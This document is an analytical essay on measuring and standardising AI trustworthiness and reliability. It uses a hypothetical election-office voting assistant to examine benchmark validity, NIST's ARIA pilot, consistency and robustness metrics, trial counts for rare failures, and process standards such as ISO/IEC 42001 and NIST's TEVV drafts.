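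*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), the largest review of the subject, covers 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined how each benchmark's makers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and calculated scores. They found weaknesses at every stage, including vague or contested definitions. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Users can't check whether a benchmark measures the right thing if its makers haven't defined what that is, even though it may do so.

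Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Twenty-six reported no measure of agreement between markers that corrects for agreement by chance. In Caban's judgement, 80% of the papers lacked a suitable and fully reported measure. That figure is much less secure than the count of 26, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and the estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% when three language models coded the same papers. But the 26 include some benchmarks that use a fixed program to check a database or run software tests. These have no second marker who could disagree, so the open question is whether the program checks the right thing.

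An examination of ten agent benchmarks, which Caban also cites, gives more direct evidence on that question. It found flawed tasks in seven of them. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A buyer who didn't know this would badly overestimate what a customer-service agent that scored 50% on those tasks could do.

Caban proposes a formula for how such faults build up. Overall validity is at most the product of three numbers, for the tasks, the simulated users and the marking:

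overall validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × marking validity

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the product is 0.42, well below any of the three. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not calculate it for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined because none had a usable figure for marking. The general point holds, since good marking cannot make up for a badly chosen task. But the formula's inputs include a distance between two sets of tasks and a coefficient of agreement between markers, and it isn't clear what their product measures, even though it is a precise number.

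Outsiders can rarely look for faults like the airline one, because developers tend to publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each question, response and mark. One of its examples compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a successor meant to be harder. The newer models still scored higher. The totals cannot show how much of this is due to better models, questions that leaked into training data, or a test that was already too easy.

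To show that such releases are practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Analysts can use data like these to find questions that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong, often because the answer key is mistaken. They can also check whether a test measures only one ability. If assistants that are good at election dates are no better than others at identification rules, a single "correctness" score averages two separate abilities, and the office should ask for both.

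One objection to publishing questions is that developers could train on them, which is why NIST keeps the test sets in its new evaluation programme hidden. A laboratory could avoid this by releasing questions only after retiring them, although this would delay finding the faults. Some of OpenEval's datasets also have responses from only 11 models, which is very few for judging a question. A voting test could also have flawless statistics for every question but include none in Spanish.

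### Why trustworthiness is the hard case

Correctness can at least sometimes be checked against facts, such as the date of an election. Trustworthiness combines several properties, and people disagree about how much each one matters. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

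Privacy and accountability can conflict. An auditor who wants to find out why the voting assistant misled someone needs a record of the conversation, but that record may reveal the voter's disability or criminal record. Deleting the record protects the voter's privacy but makes the office less accountable. NIST acknowledges that such trade-offs are common and leaves organisations to settle them according to their circumstances, without saying how much weight to give each property.

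The weights in a combined score can decide which product wins. Suppose assistant A scores 95 for accuracy and 60 for privacy, while assistant B scores 85 and 90. With equal weights, B wins by 87.5 to 77.5. If accuracy counts for 80%, A wins by 88 to 86. The result flips when the weight on accuracy passes 75%, and further testing of the assistants would not show whether the weight should be above or below that. Combining the scores this way also requires a point of privacy to be comparable to a point of accuracy, which nobody has established.

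Systems can be compared without weights. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes "measurement trees", in which raw data feed into scores for narrow properties, and those feed into scores for broader ones. It proves that trees with the same structure and formulas have a partial order, provided that the values at each point can themselves be ordered. One system then ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree. Assistants A and B could not be ranked this way, which seems accurate but doesn't help a buyer choose between them. If each of seven characteristics were equally likely to favour either system, independently of the others, one system would lead on all seven in only one of 64 comparisons on average.

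Another argument is that trustworthiness is a relation between a system and the people who rely on it, not a property of the system. Philosophers often describe trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. An experienced official who uses the assistant to draft replies, and checks each one against the law, can safely rely on it even if it gets one answer in ten wrong. A first-time voter with a question an hour before registration closes can't safely rely on the same software. The ISO/IEC definition is already partly relational, because it refers to stakeholders' expectations.

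This argument rules out a certificate that says only "trustworthy", but a standard is still possible, because standards often cover the relation between a product and its users. A child's car seat is safe for children within a certain range of sizes, and the label gives the range. A certificate for the assistant could similarly name the users and the task, for example "for members of the public asking about registration, in English". A child's height is easy to measure, but the office would have to decide which differences between voters matter, such as their language or whether they are likely to check the answer.

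### What NIST's ARIA pilot measured

NIST's ARIA programme is a serious attempt to measure part of trustworthiness with people involved. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs and plan trips.

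The pilot used three kinds of testing. In model testing, the tester gives the application a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner's list had eight, including a request for July 4th hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, such as by getting it to reveal an ending. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then fill in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also assess the conversations.

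NIST combines the results in a Contextual Robustness Index, which its *ARIA Design Document* describes as measuring whether applications can maintain "robust and trustworthy functionality across deployment contexts". The index is a measurement tree. Analysts convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. They combine these, mostly by averaging, into a score for each of the three kinds of testing, and the highest becomes the overall score. The pilot covered only one of the framework's seven characteristics, "valid and reliable".

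Greenberg and colleagues report results for three applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

| | Trip planner | TV summaries | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Comparisons within a column are more informative. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used only eight prompts, while the people who used it for an ordinary purpose had few complaints. Averaging the scores from the three kinds of testing would have given 4.16. Taking the highest score makes sense if one serious weakness is enough to make a system untrustworthy, but it also means the smallest and noisiest sample can determine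 the result.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because users missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application handles scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts don't resemble real requests. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In psychometric terms, three instruments for the same property give different results, and nobody knows which result to trust.

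Some of the indicators are also doubtful. The index for "valid and reliable" includes field testers' ratings of how satisfying the information was. A voter who was pleased with a wrong deadline from the voting assistant would therefore lower the measured risk. NIST's pilot report (2025) explains that the team matched the questions to the concept after testing, and that future evaluations could do this at the design stage. The three applications also have nearly identical annotation scores for superfluous information, with 4.69 for each in red teaming and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. The match seems more likely to come from the scoring method than from three different products being equally long-winded on three different tasks.

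NIST's tasks are also stand-ins. They use television spoilers to represent private or dangerous information that an application should withhold, so testers don't have to handle real secrets. But a developer may protect medical records much more carefully than the ending of a drama series, so this substitution requires evidence that applications that leak one also tend to leak the other.

NIST acknowledges most of the unresolved problems. It has yet to work out how to weight the indicators or carry uncertainty through the tree, and Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of the index as future work. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to the parts of such an evaluation. The tree does have one clear advantage over a single percentage, since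 readers can trace the 6.30 back to its source and decide whether to discount it.

### Whether AI evaluations deserve the name of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) doubt that "standard" is the right model for current AI evaluation. In other industries, they argue, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and products are then tested against it. In AI, the tests come first and replace the agreement. A company can publish its own test of "fairness" or "safety", report a good score, and gain some of the authority that people associate with years of negotiation in a standards body. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement about which to use, the company can also choose the ones that suit it.

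They also don't think that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because it would give more authority to tests whose value judgements remain hidden. They want experts in the relevant harm and the people affected to agree on the definition first. For the voting assistant, election lawyers and voters' groups would define a correct answer before any supplier published a score.

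Their evidence consists mainly of company statements and policy documents, so it shows more about how people talk about evaluations than about what happens to systems as a result. Some of their interpretations are also questionable. For example, they read Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a case for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote he asks for money for measurement research.

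A bigger difficulty is that agreement often produces vague definitions, as it did with the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness. A committee that includes voters' groups, suppliers and lawyers might well settle on a definition just as broad. Wider participation makes a definition more legitimate, but the disagreements return when someone has to turn it into indicators.

### Measuring before everyone agrees

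If agreement on a definition is so hard to reach, waiting for it could postpone measurement indefinitely. The best argument against defining a property first is that scientists have often refined instruments and concepts together. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they did this with temperature. Thermometers filled with different liquids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and nobody had a theory for determining which was right. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without one by testing which type of thermometer gave the most consistent readings from one instrument to another. Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature came later, and physicists then used it to correct the instruments.

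Wallach and colleagues partly agree, since they expect the cost and difficulty of measurement to force changes in the definition. The election office might find that its markers keep disagreeing about whether a condition "applies" to a voter. It could then require every test question to state the voter's age, address history and identification. The lawyers and voters' groups might not have thought of that requirement before the marking began.

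The comparison with temperature has limits because suppliers adjust their products to a published test, whereas water doesn't respond to a new temperature scale. An early, faulty definition can therefore shape the systems it was meant to measure. Revising a definition is also harder once a standard has legal force, since a supplier that passed under one definition of a correct answer might fail under the next without having changed its assistant.

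More importantly, Regnault and his rivals lacked knowledge that better experiments could supply. Experiments could also settle some disputes about trustworthiness, such as whether leaking spoilers predicts leaking private data. Other disputes are about values, such as how much of a voter's privacy the office should give up for a better audit, and test results can't settle those. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction for fairness, arguing that people who seem to disagree about formulas often disagree about what fairness is.

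Measurement can begin before everyone agrees on what trustworthiness means, provided that testers report the definition behind each result and nobody treats a result as a verdict on overall trustworthiness. Narrower properties are the most promising place to start. For example, testers can check whether an assistant gives the same voter the same deadline on Monday and on Thursday without settling how much privacy matters.

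## The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy

If an assistant gives a voter one registration deadline when asked on Monday and a different one when asked on Thursday, at least one answer is wrong, and an accuracy test may count the error. But the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the assistant gets that deadline wrong every time or only sometimes. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants want to know whether a system fails every time or only sometimes, what happens when conditions change, and how much damage a failure can do.

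In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents. They compared how several industries, including aviation, nuclear power and car-making, assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions, and robustness is steady performance when conditions change. Predictability is whether a system can detect when it is likely to fail. Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. The paper does not cover deliberate attacks.

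### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two voting assistants answer the same ten questions many times. The steady assistant always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. The erratic assistant gets each question right four times in five. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them by outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

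A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The version of the paper published at the ICML conference corrects a mistake in the preprint's calculation of this score.

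| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five right answers in a row to a random question | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Chance of at least one right answer in five | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to manage. If the election office finds the two questions that the steady assistant gets wrong, it can send them to staff, and every remaining answer will be right. Until then, the two assistants give wrong answers to the same number of voters, provided all ten questions are equally common.

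For the erratic assistant, the office could instead have the software ask each question five times and give the voter the most common answer. At least three of the five answers would be right 94% of the time, at five times the running cost. This works only if the errors are independent and the answers are short enough to compare, as dates are. It would not help the steady assistant. Outcome consistency is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding which assistant is better.

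The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per question, the erratic assistant would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a short series of results often looks steadier than the system is. With 50 runs, it would score about 0.37. A standard would have to specify the number of runs or correct for this bias.

### Steps, disruptions and harm

Two other kinds of consistency concern how an agent reaches its result. For trajectory consistency, testers compare the types of action an agent takes in different runs, and their order. They measure differences in order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. Resource consistency measures how much cost and time vary between runs. The score is e^(−CV), where CV is the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If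 identical requests cost ten cents on average, with a standard deviation of five cents, the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies:

robustness = accuracy after a change ÷ original accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy. They do this for failures in the agent's tools, changes in data format and rewording of the request. If an assistant that answers voters' questions gets 90% right as written and 81% when voters use abbreviations and make typing errors, its robustness to rewording is 0.90. An assistant that gets half right in both cases scores 1. The ratio also misses changes that cancel out. If rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right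 ones, robustness is still 1.

Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

GPT-4o, a language model, checks the record of each task for violations and rates the severity of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Only the worst violation in each task counts.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with actual outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, an agent that caused the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 would lose only 0.0025 points. They recommend treating safety as a separate hard limit.

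That doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Suppose a wrong election date has the highest severity, 1, and a wrong room number has the lowest, 0.25. An assistant that gives one voter in 100 the wrong date then scores 0.99, and so does one that sends four in 100 to the wrong room. A standard would need a separate limit for the most serious violations.

### Results for 15 models

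Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with an agent that can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

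Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The most recent leading models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same types of action across runs but in a different order.

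Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how uneven the progress was. Their scores come from two pages of the Princeton project's online results, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |
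| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency barely changed. But with only 26 tasks, small differences mean little. If an agent succeeded three times instead of five on a single task, its outcome consistency would fall by 0.037, which is more than the difference between these two models. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in overall reliability came from better confidence scores.

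On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, and the least accurate, at 12.9%, both scored 0.84. These equal scores are weaker evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate than they appear, because part of the match comes from the formula. An agent that nearly always fails has little room to be inconsistent. At 12.9% accuracy, the lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.55, compared with 0.34 at 79.2%. If the formula divided each agent's variance by the largest variance possible at its overall accuracy, instead of by 0.25 for every agent, the weak agent would score 0.64 and the strong one 0.76. A standard that measures reliability separately from accuracy should probably make this adjustment.

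The robustness results are harder to interpret. Most agents scored close to 1 when their tools failed, but their robustness to rewording on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle technical failures but have trouble with paraphrases. The failures may have been too mild. The test software disrupted 20% of tool calls, but in the published outline of the code it then retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a failure the agent had to handle. The paraphrases may also have been too harsh, since the only filters the paper describes removed stray formatting and very short texts. If GPT-4o dropped a detail while paraphrasing a task, the agent would fail through no fault of its own.

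Another weakness of the comparison over time is that some newer models may have looked less consistent because their settings allowed more variation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users change it, so these ran on their default settings. Only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones.

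### Elementary questions asked sixteen times

More recent models have also been less dependable than their accuracy suggests, even on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants with, for example, different names or a different layout.

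Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

pass^4 = [c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] ÷ [6 × 5 × 4 × 3]

Multiplying this figure across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The measure is very strict. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a single-try accuracy of 96% but scores only 0.33 for the family.

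The top five models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on a single try, at 91.2%, but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right, at 63.0%.

Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the steady assistant, with a 97.5% chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row, almost the same as its single-try accuracy. Its family score was lower mainly because it always got certain questions wrong, and one wrong answer fails the whole family of four. Asking it again would fix very few of its errors.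 A standard should therefore report variation between runs separately from variation between versions of a question.

The scores also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had already failed. Mistakes in interpreting images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and such mistakes matter little for an assistant that only handles text. The nine best models still scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only families.

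It isn't clear that people would do better. Volunteers without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the top models' single-try accuracy. Each person answered a question only once, so the result doesn't show how consistent people are. Testing the election office's telephone staff repeatedly would give a fairer baseline than assuming they never make mistakes.

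### Objections to a separate score

As long as AI agents make mistakes, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, so reliability needs its own test. Some critics would say that a separate test is unnecessary because reliability will follow from greater capability, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect system but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

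The results in *Humanity's First Exam* partly support the critics. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by family score, with only two neighbouring pairs changing places. A buyer who wanted the most reliable model could have chosen it by accuracy alone. But the scores themselves differ more than the rankings do. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose by one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the family score rose by nine, from 83.4% to 92.4%. Someone deciding whether a system is good enough to work unsupervised would learn much more from the family scores. On GAIA's longer tasks, accuracy was also a poor guide to consistency.

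Variation can also be desirable. A brainstorming tool should not offer the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reinterpret any measure that conflicts with their purpose. For the voting assistant, outcome consistency already allows for harmless variation, since two differently worded answers with the same correct deadline both count as successes. But if each supplier chose which measures to leave out, buyers could no longer compare their scores, so the standard for each kind of product would have to specify which measures to leave out.

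As with any combined score, the weights are open to objection, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their measures and equal weights are subjective. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, divides reliability into three dimensions instead of four. On GAIA, the top-ranked agent had an overall score of 0.85 and the next 0.84, but doubling the weight on robustness would reverse their order. Erratic running costs also lower an agent's score as much as erratic results do, although running costs don't matter to a voter who has been given the wrong deadline.

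A standard could avoid the problem by not using the average. In comments on a NIST draft about benchmark testing, researchers at Princeton University recommended reporting each dimension separately. The draft treats the number of times a tester repeats each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement. They also want testers to state whether a person will review the system's output before it takes effect, since that affects how many errors are acceptable.

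Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for general claims about agents, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that they used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark and that a language model judged safety, and they describe the framework as a starting point. The claim that reliability lags behind capability depends on their results, so it needs to be tested on more tasks and newer models. The case for repeated testing holds whatever the trend among commercial models, because accuracy would not distinguish the steady assistant from the erratic one.

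### What it takes to show that failures are rare

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure, which none of these scores measures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for a general-purpose agent, because people can ask it to do almost anything, its environment keeps changing and it is often unclear what counts as a failure. They offer their measures as a practical substitute while researchers work on those problems.

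The election office is in a better position because its assistant has a narrow job. The office could define a failure as a wrong deadline, draw questions from last year's enquiries and keep the software version the same. It could then set a limit on the failure rate, and the difficulty would be the amount of testing required.

If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below r at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

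n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r), or roughly 3 ÷ r when r is small

Supporting a claim that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. The number rises to about 3,000 for a rate below 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 for a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the test plan allows one failure, the 1% claim needs about 470 trials.

The agent benchmarks are far too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if an agent broke no rules on any of the 26 τ-bench tasks, the result would only support the claim that its violation rate on similar tasks is below about 11%. Running each task five times helps measure consistency, but the 130 runs don't count as 130 independent tasks.

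Marking 300,000 conversations at one minute each would take 5,000 hours. The marking would also have to be very accurate, because a marker who wrongly failed one correct answer in 1,000 would report about 300 failures by a flawless assistant. Someone could recheck those, but failures that the marker missed would be harder to find. If the marker caught only half of the real failures, the tester would need twice as many trials with no reported failures to support the same claim.

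Other industries set targets that trials alone cannot verify. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore also require evidence about how a manufacturer designed, built and checked the system, and nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a plant could fail. Nobody can yet break a language model into parts with known failure rates, but an auditor can examine how its supplier developed and tested it.

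## The case for standardising the process instead of the result

The aviation regulators' approach suggests another kind of AI standard. It would set out how an organisation should choose its tests, record the results, monitor the system after release and deal with failures, but not what score the system must reach. An auditor would check whether the organisation had done those things.

For the voting assistant, such a standard might require the supplier to list the ways in which a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their vote, choose tests to match the list, and have people outside the development team run them. The supplier would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the electoral law changed, and investigate every complaint. The standard would not specify 90% or any other figure.

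### Why a fixed score may be the wrong thing to standardise

NIST took this approach in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST decided against detailed technical content because the field is "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". The standard would instead define terms and help organisations design tests for their own systems.

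AI changes quickly, which is a problem for any standard that names a benchmark. Committees often take years to agree on a text, and by then the leading models may all score close to 100% on the chosen test. An instruction to pick a test that can still separate good systems from bad ones would remain useful. But rapid change matters less for limits based on consequences. A limit of "no more than one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers" wouldn't become obsolete when a better model came out, because a missed deadline would harm a voter as much as before.

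NIST also argues that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria, and that testing may never fully settle heavily debated questions such as what counts as ethical behaviour. The election office might want the assistant to be even-handed about a disputed identification rule. A standard based only on scores would have to ignore even-handedness or replace it with something countable, such as the number of words given to each side. A process standard could require the supplier to consult both sides, record their objections and explain its decision. This wouldn't prove that the assistant is even-handed, but critics could examine the recorded objections and the supplier's explanation.

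Test results also go out of date. If the supplier replaces the model in October, the September score was measured on a product that voters no longer use. A duty to retest after each change applies to every later version. No single limit suits every use, either. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate people would accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis.

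A process standard can also make an organisation ask whether it is testing the right thing. NIST distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Suppose the specification says that the assistant's answers must match the election office's published guidance, and the guidance still gives last year's deadline. An assistant that repeats the old deadline passes verification, but proper validation should expose the mistake. Validation depends on knowing the users and the setting, so the supplier can't do it without the office.

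### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for quality management and information security. An organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct what went wrong. An annex lists controls for such things as data, event logs and information for users. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so in writing.

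One of these controls requires the organisation to define how, and by what criteria, it will verify and validate its systems. The main text requires it to decide what to measure, how and when. Two certified suppliers could therefore measure entirely different things.

An outside body can audit the arrangements and issue a certificate. These auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists it as published. The certificate applies to the management system within a stated scope. Buyers should read the scope, since a supplier could certify one department and build the voting assistant in another.

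Suppose a supplier decides that 80% of the assistant's answers must be acceptable. It runs the test as planned, gets 84%, records the result and approves the release. The supplier could deserve its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though about one in six of the assistant's answers was unacceptable. An auditor might object if the 80% target conflicted with the supplier's own risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure for overruling that target.

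Unlike a test score, the certificate still gives the election office evidence that the supplier has someone responsible for complaints, keeps records and has a procedure for fixing faults. If a voter reports in the last week before an election that the assistant gave a wrong deadline, those arrangements may matter more than whether it scored 93% or 95% in the summer.

### General methods with limits for each sector

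Bisconti and Galisai propose keeping the general process and adding limits. General standards would define families of tests, the records a provider must keep and the form of the evidence. A "profile" for each sector would add its own metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. A profile for rail transport and one for clinical software could use the same robustness tests with different thresholds, and laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

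A profile for public election information might allow at most one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers and require tests in every language the office uses with voters, with a new test after any change in electoral law. The general standard would explain how to draw the questions and calculate the result. To support a claim that its system meets the error limit, a supplier would need about 3,000 answers without a wrong deadline.

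The proposal also defines reproducibility in practical terms for systems whose outputs vary. The laboratory first fixes the software versions and the random seed, a number that determines a program's chance choices, and measures a baseline score. It then changes the conditions to resemble real use, such as by switching hardware or rewording questions, and reports how much the score changes. The supplier provides a packaged test environment so that another laboratory can repeat the work, and declares which parts of the system behave unpredictably.

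Suppose the voting assistant scores 92% at baseline, between 91% and 93% on other hardware, and 84% when voters make typing errors. If the profile allows scores to move up to three points from baseline, the assistant fails on typing errors because its score drops by eight. A limit on movement alone would let a consistently poor assistant pass, as the robustness ratio would, so the profile also needs a minimum score.

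When nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for harm. The election office could let its telephone staff use the assistant first, then offer it to a tenth of the website's visitors. The supplier would maintain an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence and states the remaining risk. The supplier would update it after retraining the model or changing its data.

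Under this scheme, people who know the sector decide each limit, which is an advantage over a single figure for all AI. A committee for election software would still find it hard to agree on how many wrong deadlines to tolerate. Bisconti and Galisai illustrate what a profile would contain but don't propose values for the limits. They also warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology could each assume that the other is checking a particular control.

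General-purpose models are a harder case because they don't belong to a sector. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by AI developers, compares them with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It argues that testers can specify requirements for the X-ray program fairly easily because its inputs and outputs are tightly limited, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore wants separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models.

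The forum also asks NIST to distinguish models from the systems that companies build on them, because deployed systems usually add safeguards and some risks appear only in particular applications. This distinction suggests a partial answer. A profile could apply to whatever the election office puts on its website, since the voting assistant belongs to a sector even though the language model behind it does not.

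### The American and international drafts

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for tests that software runs and marks. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

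Several of the practices would help a buyer question a supplier's score. According to Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims. The emerging practices it lists include releasing full transcripts and measuring a system's worst behaviour when the stakes are high. An election office with transcripts could look for answers that the marking program wrongly accepted.

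The other main draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers more than benchmarks. NIST released it for comment in August and describes it in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Under this framework, an organisation puts a system through several events, as in a decathlon. The events and measuring tools produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

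Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the framework's four stages. In the first, "articulate and organize", the election office might say that its objective is to ensure nobody loses a vote by following the assistant's advice. In "define and construct", its blocks could be correct deadlines and complete conditions, its events could be a set of scripted questions and a trial with volunteers, and one of its tools could be a marking guide. It would collect the data in "apply and measure". In "synthesize and interrogate", it might conclude that the evidence supports using the assistant in English but not yet in Spanish.

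Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, sees this flexibility as part of the framework's value. It helps an organisation that is testing one system for its own use, but it makes suppliers as hard for a buyer to compare as TS 4213 does.

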